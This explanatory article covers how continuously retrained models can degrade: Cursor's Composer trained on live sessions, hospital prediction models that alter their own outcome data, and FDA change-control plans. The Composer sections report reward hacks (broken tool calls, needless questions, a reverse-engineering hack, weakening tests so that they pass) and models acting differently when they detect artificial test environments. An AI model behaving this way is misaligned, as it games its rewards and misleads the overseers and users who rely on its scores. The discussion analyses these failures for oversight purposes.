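Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on a live product, because the model can exploit any fault in how Cursor collects data or computes rewards. They argue that it is also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will react badly to cheating, whereas a simulator would just give the model a higher score. In their view, each attempted hack therefore helps to reveal a fault, much as a bug report would.

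Training on real sessions avoids two problems with simulation. A simulator can't fully reproduce the person giving the instructions, and a model may detect that its environment is artificial. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says that models sometimes detect a fake environment and try tricks there that they do not use in production.

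But both of Composer's hacks arose with real users in the loop. Users who received a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but the training process discarded those sessions. Cursor says it discovered the needless questions through its own monitoring, and does not mention complaints. Jackson and colleagues correctly write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but reward hacking occurs when it doesn't. Users can expose a hack only if they notice it and react in a way that the software records, and if the reward counts that reaction against the model.

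Developers can also detect cheating in simulated training. To train Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor removed features from working programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them so that they passed automatic tests. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor* relays the company's report that new reward hacks appeared, including one that involved reverse engineering. These hacks would have looked like successes from the score alone, so staff must have examined how the model achieved it.

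Insecure code is a harder case because the user may have no reason to complain. Suppose a programmer asks for a login page, and the agent writes one that inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. The page works for honest visitors. The programmer tests it, keeps the edit and moves on, so the session counts as a success by both user measures in Cursor's A/B test. But an attacker may be able to copy the customer records by typing a database command into the name field. If that happens three months later, Cursor could have deployed 432 more checkpoints by then, and nothing in the process Jackson and colleagues describe would connect the theft to the edit that allowed it.

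The reward could even favour the insecure version, because safe code may be longer, take longer to write or reject input that the programmer wanted to accept. If users kept the unsafe page 92% of the time and the safe one 90%, training would move slightly towards the unsafe one without anyone intending it. A security test on successive checkpoints could show whether Composer has changed in this way. None of the five behaviour tests in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* is about security, although the code-quality test might catch some flaws and Cursor may have tests it has not described.

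Other harms are just as hard for the user to see. An agent can make a failing test pass by weakening the test, or write code that runs well with a hundred customers but badly with a million. Some of the people affected never use Cursor, such as the customers whose records the login page was meant to protect.

Users also cannot see where their data go. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor's engineers found a potential problem in the weeks before the August 2026 launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent that Cursor was developing. The fact that staff investigated does not mean that data leaked, but if any had, programmers could not have detected it from the quality of the code they received.

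Cursor expects feedback to improve as agents take on longer jobs, because a user who returns after several hours will judge a complete result. That should help users notice problems such as an unfinished feature, but they can still miss a security flaw. The company is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Each would learn from a smaller group of users, and tests of the general model would not fully cover it.

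### How small misses add up

Frequent retraining gives a test suite many chances to miss something. Let *p* be the chance that a deployed checkpoint contains a harmful regression that the tests failed to detect. If the chance is the same each time and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one among *n* checkpoints is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A year has 8,760 hours, so a five-hour cycle allows at most 1,752 checkpoints. With that many checkpoints and *p* at 0.1%, the chance of at least one miss in a year is about 83%. The 0.1% is invented because Cursor has not published an estimate, and the true value could be much higher or lower. The table shows how much the yearly chance depends on *p*.

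| Chance of a miss per checkpoint | 4 checkpoints a year | 365 a year | 1,752 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 3.6% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 31% | 83% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The actual number of releases is probably below 1,752, because Cursor describes five hours as the fastest pace and holds back checkpoints that fail its tests. The assumption that misses are independent is also doubtful, because each checkpoint starts from the previous one's weights and faces largely the same tests. Tests that miss a fault once are likely to miss it again, so misses would cluster. In the most extreme case, there would be a 0.1% chance that every checkpoint in the year has a miss, and otherwise none would.

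Comparing across a row also makes infrequent releases look safer than they are. A quarterly release usually contains far more changes than a five-hour update. If it contained the equivalent of 438 small updates, each with a 0.1% chance of an undetected fault, it would have about a 35% chance of containing at least one fault, and the chance over four releases would again be 83%. Splitting the same changes into smaller releases does not by itself add risk, but a faster schedule limits how much testing each change can receive. Three months leaves time for outside security specialists to attack the model's code, while five hours leaves time mainly for automatic tests.

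Frequent releases also let Cursor correct faults quickly. If users notice that Monday morning's checkpoint is worse, Cursor can replace it by the afternoon. A fault that nobody notices can carry over to the next checkpoint, which starts from the same weights.

Tests can also miss a gradual decline, because a rule against "significant" regressions has to allow for chance. On a hypothetical benchmark of 500 tasks, a model that solves 61% has a sampling error of about four points either way, so a true loss of half a point would look like noise. Ten such losses, which could happen in about two days, would add up to five points. The remedy, as for any slow drift, is to compare new versions with a fixed earlier one.

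### The base model that Cursor did not name

Users of a constantly retrained model might at least want to know which model it started from. Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026, and its post *Introducing Composer 2* credits the improvement to the company's "first continued pretraining run". Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Continuing it requires an already pretrained model, which the post does not name.

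People outside Cursor identified the base model as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup backed by Alibaba and Tencent. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours by routing the editor's traffic through a program that displayed outgoing requests, one of which contained the model's identifier. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead credits Kimi's employees with the discovery.

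Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduced, and said that Cursor had access to Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting firm, under an authorised commercial partnership. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base. Cursor then named Kimi in its technical report, and Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, thanked the team behind Kimi.

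Robinson's figure is reasonable evidence that Composer 2 was not just Kimi under another name. On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The difference is smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing. Composer 2 scored 73.7 there, while Kimi scored 65.1 in Cursor's setup and 73.0 in Moonshot's own. But a customer cannot tell from a share of computing which of the base model's behaviors survived the later training. That training might have removed a rare fault in Kimi, or left it in place because none of Cursor's tasks affected it.

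Without the base model's name, customers could not look up what researchers had found about Kimi K2.5, such as weaknesses or prompts that make it misbehave, and check whether the same was true of Composer 2. A company with rules about which countries or developers its software may come from could not apply them to Composer 2. A team that used Kimi to review Composer's code might have thought the review was independent, although both models came from the same base and could miss the same errors.

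Customers could still judge Composer 2 by its results, and that may have been enough for everyday coding. But VentureBeat found no sign that Cursor offered the model outside its editor, which makes it harder for outsiders to run thousands of test questions. Fynn's method worked because the identifier was readable in the traffic. If Cursor had removed it, customers would have needed tests that identify a hidden model from its answers.

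The *Composer 2 Technical Report* later explained the choice of base model. Cursor compared Kimi K2.5 with two other open models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on coding knowledge, keeping track of changes to a file, and predicting the company's own code. Kimi scored highest on coding knowledge, at 83.2%, while DeepSeek did best on the other two. Cursor chose Kimi because it performed well overall and ran efficiently on the company's systems. The published comparison includes no security or safety test. Anyone can download Kimi's weights, so a customer could have run such tests directly, but only after learning that Cursor had built on Kimi.

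Willison noticed that Cursor's description of the first Composer, launched in October 2025, also did not say whether the company had started from an existing open model, and that a Cursor researcher was evasive when people asked. Composer 2.5 again used Kimi K2.5, and this time the base was publicly known. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed. In *Model Drop*, handyai adds that the launch came without a system card, the safety report that many developers publish with a new model.

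By 8 July 2026, Cursor had removed its public documentation pages on Composer 1.5 and Composer 2, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), and had added one for Grok 4.5, a model developed jointly with SpaceX's AI unit. Cursor's *Grok 4.6*, a help page from August, still recommended Composer for everyday coding and stated that the company was not retiring it. A customer that had approved Composer 2 in March could keep using a product called Composer, but Cursor had removed the page describing the approved version less than four months later.

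## Hospital prediction models retrained on outcomes they have changed

Cursor's models learn from users' reactions to code that earlier versions wrote. Hospital prediction models can alter their own training data more directly, because staff act on a prediction to stop it coming true. For example, a model predicts from blood tests and vital signs that a patient will probably deteriorate, so staff treat the patient early and the patient recovers. The patient's record then shows worrying measurements followed by a good outcome. If engineers retrain the model on such records, it underestimates the danger those measurements indicate.

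### What the retrained model learns

In a hypothetical hospital, a model flags 160 patients. With usual care, 80 of them (50%) would deteriorate. The alarms lead staff to treat all 160 early, which prevents 40 of these deteriorations, so the records show that only 40 (25%) deteriorated. A model retrained on these records will estimate a risk of about 25% for similar patients. If staff respond only to risks above 30%, they will not treat the next 160 similar patients early, and 80 will deteriorate instead of 40.

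Retraining does the most harm to the patients who benefit most from treatment. Suppose 80 of the flagged patients are dehydrated and 80 have a severe infection, and that 40 in each group would deteriorate with usual care. Early treatment prevents deterioration in 35 of the dehydrated patients but only 5 of the infected ones. The records now show deterioration rates of 6% for the dehydrated patients and 44% for the infected ones. The retrained model keeps flagging infected patients but stops flagging dehydrated ones, who then miss the early treatment that would have prevented most of their deteriorations.

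Before retraining, the loop looks like data drift, because the model scores old records as it always did but its predictions no longer match patients' outcomes. Retraining, the usual remedy, would build the effect of treatment into the model. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) gives a mathematical example in which such updating makes a better model appear worse.

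Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how successful treatment of flagged patients would affect the measured accuracy of a published patient-record model. They marked a share of the flagged but untreated patients as treated, then deleted the bad outcome for a share of those who had suffered one. As they raised both shares towards 100%, the model's measured accuracy fell significantly, although its predictions had not changed. A hospital that relied on such figures alone might retrain or abandon a model because its warnings had helped prevent bad outcomes.

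### The Mount Sinai simulations

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much damage retraining could do, using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The final version appeared in the Annals of Internal Medicine as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023).

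In the first simulation, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten consecutive periods. They trained a model on one period to predict death after admission to intensive care, simulated its use in the next period, and then retrained it. To imitate successful treatment, they changed some of the deaths that the model had correctly predicted to survivals, with the share ranging from 5% to 75%. After each retraining, they reset the alarm threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths. Any loss of quality would therefore show up mainly as false alarms.

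Even when only 5% of correct alarms saved a patient, one retraining cut the model's specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Specificity is the share of survivors the model does not flag, so out of every 1,000 survivors it now flagged 730 instead of 560. The AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random survivor, fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance levelled off after two or three retrainings. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the invented hospital.

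These losses are large for so few altered records, and a second assumption probably explains part of them. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that staff might neglect a patient after a reassuring prediction, so their simulation changed 1% of correctly unflagged survivors into deaths. In a unit with 10,000 patients and 1,000 deaths, the 5% share would remove 45 deaths from the records, and neglect would add about 40 among patients who had looked fairly safe. To still catch 90% of deaths, a retrained model would have to flag many more such patients. The researchers write that retraining impairs a model even without neglect, but their main figures combine the two effects.

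Using one model can also degrade a different model trained later. In the second simulation, staff at the New York hospitals used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, and engineers later trained a separate model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When half of the correct kidney alarms prevented the injury, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records. The death model's specificity was 0.54, compared with 0.63 if nobody had used the kidney model. Its builders might not know about the kidney model, and they could not tell from a patient's measurements that the kidney model had influenced the outcome.

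In the third simulation, staff used the kidney and mortality models together, without retraining. Acting on one model's prediction changed the patient enough to put the other model's prediction out of date. When staff acted on 75% of correct alarms, accuracy among predictions that were still valid fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for the kidney model and from 0.49 to 0.35 for the mortality model. Recalculating every prediction after a change in treatment would avoid this, but the hospital would have to keep collecting fresh measurements.

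The harm at a real hospital would depend on how often staff follow the model and how well the treatment works. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* acknowledges that hospitals rarely know either in advance. The simulations are better evidence that this feedback loop can cause serious harm than of how much it causes at any particular hospital.

### Predictions that staff make come true

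A model's wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicted. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) consider a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. The doctor believes the prediction and gives palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The record then matches the prediction, and a model retrained on it will flag more patients of the same kind.

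The simulation used 31,269 intensive-care stays from Beth Israel Deaconess, which also supplied the data for the Boston results of Vaid and colleagues, so the two sets of results provide little evidence about whether hospitals differ. The model initially flagged 20% of survivors. Under complete trust, every false alarm was recorded as a death, and the false alarm rate kept rising through 50 updates. The AUC barely changed because it depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients, which stayed much the same while the line between flagged and unflagged patients moved. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the rising false alarm rate.

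False alarms rose fastest when updates used only the newest batch of records. Refitting on all the data slowed the rise because the original records diluted the false ones. Adam and colleagues also found that the feedback loop was weaker when doctors trusted the model less. They describe their study as a worst-case analysis, and real doctors do not follow every prediction.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case of a self-fulfilling prediction. A hospital offers ECMO, a scarce therapy in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted chance of survival of at least 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients who have severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. They do not receive ECMO and die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improved enough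 to save such patients, the hospital's records would never show it, because none of them would receive it.

A model that harms patients may even appear more accurate after deployment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that uses a model to reserve palliative radiotherapy for patients with longer predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten survival but respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit, they die sooner, and the model separates short from long survivors better than before. The paper also proves, in the same mathematical setting, that if a model's predicted risks match observed rates both before and after its introduction, it changed no outcomes and so was useless for decisions. By that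 reasoning, the gap between the 50% predicted and 25% observed in the invented hospital is the benefit of the alarms.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put the problem in a general form. Standard theory assumes that training examples come from a fixed distribution. They let the distribution depend on the model in use and write it *D*(*θ*), where *θ* stands for the model's weights. Let ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) be the model's loss, or error, on an example *Z*. Its performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

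PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Retraining solves an easier problem, because it takes the data produced under the old model as given:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

Suppose staff at the invented hospital do more for patients with higher predicted risk, so that a prediction *p* leads to an observed deterioration rate of 0.5 − 0.5*p*. The first model predicts 50%, and 25% of patients deteriorate. The second, trained on those outcomes, predicts 25%, so staff do less and 37.5% deteriorate. Later models predict 37.5%, 31.3% and 34.4%, and the predictions approach 33.3%, where the prediction matches the outcome.

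Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. *ε* limits how far the data can move for a given change in the weights, *γ* is the minimum curvature of the loss, and *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, *γ*/*β* is 1. In the hospital, *ε* is 0.5, so each retraining halves the distance to the stable point.

An alarm threshold violates the condition, because a tiny change in predicted risk can switch treatment on or off. With the 30% threshold described earlier, a model retrained on only the newest records alternates indefinitely between predicting 50% and 25%. Patients admitted under the versions that predict 25% get no alarm, because their predicted risk is below the threshold.

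Even when retraining converges, the stable model may not be the best one. The table compares three predictions for the 160 patients when staff respond in proportion to risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients who deteriorate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (original model) | 40 | 0.250 |
| 37.5% (lowest performative risk) | 50 | 0.219 |
| 33.3% (stable under retraining) | 53 | 0.222 |

The stable model is slightly less accurate than the most accurate one available, and more patients deteriorate under it than under either of the others. The original model has the largest error, but the fewest patients deteriorate under it. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that a loss function can encode quite different objectives, from accurate predictions to good outcomes, and squared error encodes only accuracy.

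When a model has little influence on its data and the loss is well behaved, the stable model must be close to the one with the lowest performative risk. If the influence is stronger, the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the weights with the highest performative risk.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines models that strongly influence the outcomes they predict. It treats the average outcome as a part that the model cannot affect plus *b* times the prediction. If engineers add a penalty *δ* on large predictions during training, retraining converges if and only if |*b*| < 1 + *δ*. A large enough penalty therefore makes retraining converge however strong the model's influence is, but it also shrinks the predictions.

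If *b* stays constant, engineers can calculate it from three successive models. The hospital's first three predicted 50%, 25% and 37.5%. The second change (+12.5 points) is −0.5 times the first (−25 points), so *b* is −0.5, and the part that the model cannot affect is 25% + 0.5 × 50%, or 50%. This is the patients' risk without alarms, which does not appear in the hospital's records. But Hardt shows that the calculation fails if patients or their response to the model change between updates.

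### A model left alone also decays

Hospitals retrain prediction models because patients and medical practice change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews a study of five kinds of model that predicted the risks of heart surgery, using UK records from 2012 to 2019. The study found strong evidence that the models' performance declined as the data changed and different variables became important.

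The simulation by Adam and colleagues provides evidence both for and against updating. A model trained on the earliest two years of records and never updated did much worse than one updated every year when there was no feedback, but better when there was. A hospital that does not know how strongly its model affects outcomes cannot tell which result applies to it.

A model's performance can also decay for reasons unrelated to outcomes, such as a change in equipment. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator. It describes a breast-screening model whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment, although nobody had changed the model. Engineers can correct such a fault by adjusting the decision threshold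 for the new software, without retraining the model on outcomes it has influenced.

More often, several causes act together. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, an early alarm may change a patient's physiology, the tests that doctors order and how measurements relate to the diagnosis. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, working out how much each cause contributes to a decline in performance remains an open problem.

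There is still little evidence from live use. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* followed a model that predicts death after surgery and found a statistically significant but modest fall in AUC compared with the original test. That test had included outpatients as well as inpatients, so a different mix of patients could explain the fall.

### Recording, withholding and estimating

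A hospital can start by recording who saw each prediction and what they did in response. Without these records, analysts cannot tell whether a patient who was predicted to die survived because staff intervened or because the prediction was wrong. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid recommending that health systems promptly start tracking patients affected by predictions.

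Recording whether staff acted on a prediction does not by itself repair the training data. Vaid and colleagues retrained the mortality model with this record as an extra input, and separately with the patients whose predictions had been acted on removed from the data. Neither method restored the specificity the model had lost. Ansari and colleagues warn that a model given treatment as an input may learn that treatment raises the risk, unless it accounts for everything that led doctors to treat some patients and not others.

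Adam and colleagues found that dropping every flagged patient from the new data worked better against self-fulfilling predictions, doing almost as well as removing only the false records. In the invented hospital, though, this would delete the new records of all 160 patients with the dangerous measurements, so engineers would have to rely on old records for the group that most needs accurate predictions.

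Withholding alarms from a random group of flagged patients would show what happens without the model. To measure a 50% rate to within five percentage points, the invented hospital would need about 385 such patients, and about 96 of them would deteriorate when an alarm would have prevented it. Using a smaller group would harm fewer people but give a less certain answer. Withholding alarms is easier to justify when a model is new and nobody knows whether it helps. Ansari and colleagues warn that once staff rely on a model, withholding its output may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce their care. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test, OP-AB, that gives only a yes or no on whether predictions are changing outcomes. It also requires experiments on real cases, and it leaves open what to do if the answer is yes.

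Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals, units or teams to work with or without the model. This would test whether patients do better when the model is used, which can't be determined from accuracy figures. But a trial can take years, and the model may be out of date before the trial ends.

Causal adjustment avoids withholding alarms by estimating what would have happened without them. For flagged patients, the correction proposed by Ansari and colleagues is

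P(*D*₀ | *A*) = P(*D* | *A*) − CE / P(*A*)

where *A* means that the model raised an alarm, *D* that the patient deteriorated, and *D*₀ that the patient would have deteriorated without the model. CE is the change in the deterioration rate that the model caused across all patients. In the invented hospital, the model prevented 40 deteriorations among 1,000 patients, so CE is −0.04. The corrected rate is 0.25 + 0.04/0.16, or 50%, which is the right answer. In simulations, the corrected figures tracked the true ones closely even when the uncorrected rate among flagged patients was wrong by about 65%.

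The hospital has to estimate CE from the effect of treatment, and doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, which can make a treatment look less effective than it is. If analysts thought early treatment cut the risk by 10 points when it really cut it by 25, they would calculate a rate of 35% instead of 50%. The method does not require withholding alarms from any patient, but a model retrained on an estimate that is too low would understate the danger for every similar patient. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alarms and makes one yes-or-no prediction per patient. Balcarcel and colleagues favour going further by training models to predict what would happen under each possible treatment, but such models depend on similar assumptions unless the data come from randomised trials.

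A hospital that buys its model, as many do for sepsis, may be unable to apply these corrections. It holds the treatment records, but the supplier decides what goes into the next version, and a regulator may have to approve the change. Vaid and colleagues criticise the "fire-and-forget" installation of models inside electronic record systems, often by the companies that sell those systems. Other researchers may train models on the same records without knowing which outcomes an earlier model had changed.

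## Medical devices whose future changes are approved in advance

Software that diagnoses or predicts illness often counts as a medical device, so its maker can't retrain it at will. In the United States, most such software needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale, and a significant change has traditionally required another application. The FDA can now authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. Once the plan is authorised, the maker can release any update that follows it without applying again.

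### Why device law assumed a fixed product

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. This works well for an artificial hip, whose design is fixed once it is implanted. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a moderate-risk device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. After a significant change, the maker of a 510(k) device generally files a new 510(k), and the maker of a device with premarket approval files a supplement.

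*Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024 the FDA had given 1,678 devices premarket approval and received 53,315 supplements, or about 32 per device. It also reports that approval of some AI devices has taken more than a year. At that pace, a company that retrained its model every quarter would always have about four applications waiting. Makers therefore sold "locked" models, which stay as the FDA authorised them and go out of date like the invented bank's loan model.

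Reviewing each change also protects patients and buyers. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, point out that companies have sometimes changed medical products for financial reasons, for example to extend a patent or to sell an old product as a new one. Frequent changes also make it harder for a competitor to show that its own product is better. An alternative to case-by-case review has to stop financially motivated changes like these as well as harmful ones.

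The FDA proposed the PCCP in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The agency published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. It issued a new version on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The 2025 version has the same title and three parts. Unlike the 2022 statute, the guidance is not binding.

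### The three parts of a plan

ContaCT, a program that the FDA authorised in 2018, checks brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerts a specialist. In its original study, it flagged 87% of the patients who had a blockage (its sensitivity) and did not flag 89% of those who had none (its specificity). Feng and colleagues suggest that its maker might later want to train it on more scans or add information from patients' records. A PCCP for such a program would have to cover three subjects.

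The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. In the 2024 text, the FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, so "improve the algorithm" would be too vague. The maker could plan to retrain the program on new scans from the same kind of patients, adapt it to scans from another make of scanner, or improve its results for a particular group of patients. The description should also state how often the maker expects to release updates and whether every hospital will receive the same version.

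The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will carry out each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data.** The maker explains how it will collect new examples and keep the test data away from the people and programs that train the model. Test data should generally come from several hospitals that did not supply training data.
- **Retraining.** The protocol identifies which parts of the model may change and what will start a retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift in the inputs.
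- **Performance.** The maker fixes the measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance, and compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version.
- **Release.** The protocol explains how users will learn about an update and how the maker will monitor the device afterwards.

If a new version misses its pass mark, the maker must record the failure and must not release the change. The maker may rerun the test only if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a corrupted file. This exception is sensible, but the maker conducts the investigation, and a company that looks harder for mistakes after a failure than after a success will pass too often.

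The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change. The maker compares the unmodified device with a version that has only one of the changes, repeats this for each change, and then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. OpenAI's April 2025 update shows why the last step is necessary, since each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

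### What still needs a new application

A maker must submit a new application for a significant change that is missing from the plan, or for a planned change that cannot meet the plan's methods or pass marks. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a legal summary of the 2025 version, adds that every change must stay within the device's intended use. For instance, the maker of ContaCT could not use a plan to turn it into a program that finds brain tumours. A company that departs from its plan may be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction.

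The FDA does not rule out automatic updates, in which software changes the model without human review. The 2024 text explicitly covers such "continuous learning", but the agency notes that this adds complexity. It recommends that makers limit how far an automatic update can go and discuss their plans with the agency before applying. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a PCCP is not blanket permission for a device to learn by itself. According to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, AI devices on the market are generally still locked between controlled updates.

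A plan can also allow a device to adapt to each hospital separately, which makes testing harder. If a hospital sees 40 patients a year with a blocked artery, a measured sensitivity of 87% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The hospital could have a much worse version than its neighbours for a year before anyone could tell from its results. If all hospitals used the same version, the maker could pool their results.

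### Few makers have used the option

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of 794 (5.4%) had such a plan, but the number is growing. Carvalho and colleagues had counted 15 AI devices with a plan by the end of 2024.

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, gives the study's figures for what the public can learn about the plans.

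| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

These figures measure public reporting, so the file that the FDA reviewed may contain elements missing from the public documents. For about a quarter of the plans, however, a hospital cannot find out from those documents how it will hear about an update. Where makers did describe a notification plan, only 30% relied on writing to users directly. The other 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, which a radiologist who has used a program for two years may not reread.

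Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and say that unidentified barriers remain. Some makers may not intend to make changes large enough to need a plan. Others may find it hard to predict their changes and set the pass marks years ahead. The FDA can also authorise a device after its maker withdraws an unsatisfactory plan, and a company that wants to start selling quickly may prefer that to more rounds of questions.

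### Fibresolve version 2

Fibresolve, made by the California company IMVARIA, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it, and doctors who remain unsure may have to remove a piece of lung to examine. Version 1 analysed only a chest CT scan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used its PCCP to add a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Version 2 combines the two models, and uses only version 1 when the extra information is missing.

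The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required version 2 to be non-inferior to version 1 with a margin of 10 percentage points, meaning the data had to rule out a true drop in score of 10 points or more. Version 2 passed easily, because the largest plausible drop was 1.2 points in sensitivity and 0.5 points in specificity. The plausible ranges for both differences include zero, so the study gives good evidence that version 2 is not much worse but only weak evidence that it is better.

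Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a *p*-value of 1.00 from a McNemar test, which compares paired answers. As they applied it, the test compares only how often the two versions gave a positive answer, and each version flagged exactly 63 patients. The result therefore does not show which version was more accurate. The versions disagreed about ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time.

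A ten-point margin is generous for a test that starts at 41%, because a new version could miss about a quarter of the cases that version 1 finds and still fall within it. The company based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance, which is 31.0% for these 300 patients, ten points below the measured figure. This method has little to do with how many missed diagnoses patients should accept, and a smaller original study would have produced a wider margin.

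The plan did contain a stricter requirement. Version 2 had to meet the original device's targets of a sensitivity significantly above 30% and a specificity significantly above 80%. To meet the sensitivity target, it had to find about 33 of the 83 IPF patients. A version that found 30 would probably have passed the non-inferiority test but failed this one. Another advantage of a fixed target is that it stays the same when a new version replaces an old one.

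IMVARIA staff co-wrote the study. Under a PCCP, the FDA does not review each result before release, so IMVARIA both designed the update and judged whether it was good enough. Others can check the arithmetic in the published results, but the details of the model's design and training remain proprietary.

The choice of patients matters more, because they were the same 300 that IMVARIA had used to test version 1. Their records date from 2005 to 2018. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a new, independent validation. The update also did not help the patients who are hardest to diagnose, those whose lung capacity was still fairly normal. Both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases in that group.

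### Bio-creep

Version 2 was Fibresolve's first update, so its predecessor was also the original. For later versions, a maker has to decide whether to compare against the predecessor or the original, and the choice can make a large difference. Suppose that a device starts with 90% sensitivity, each update loses three points, the margin is 10 points, and the tests are large enough to measure sensitivity exactly.

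| Version | Sensitivity | Loss from predecessor | Loss from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 87% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Update 2 | 84% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Update 3 | 81% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Update 4 | 78% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Update 5 | 75% | 3 points | 15 points |

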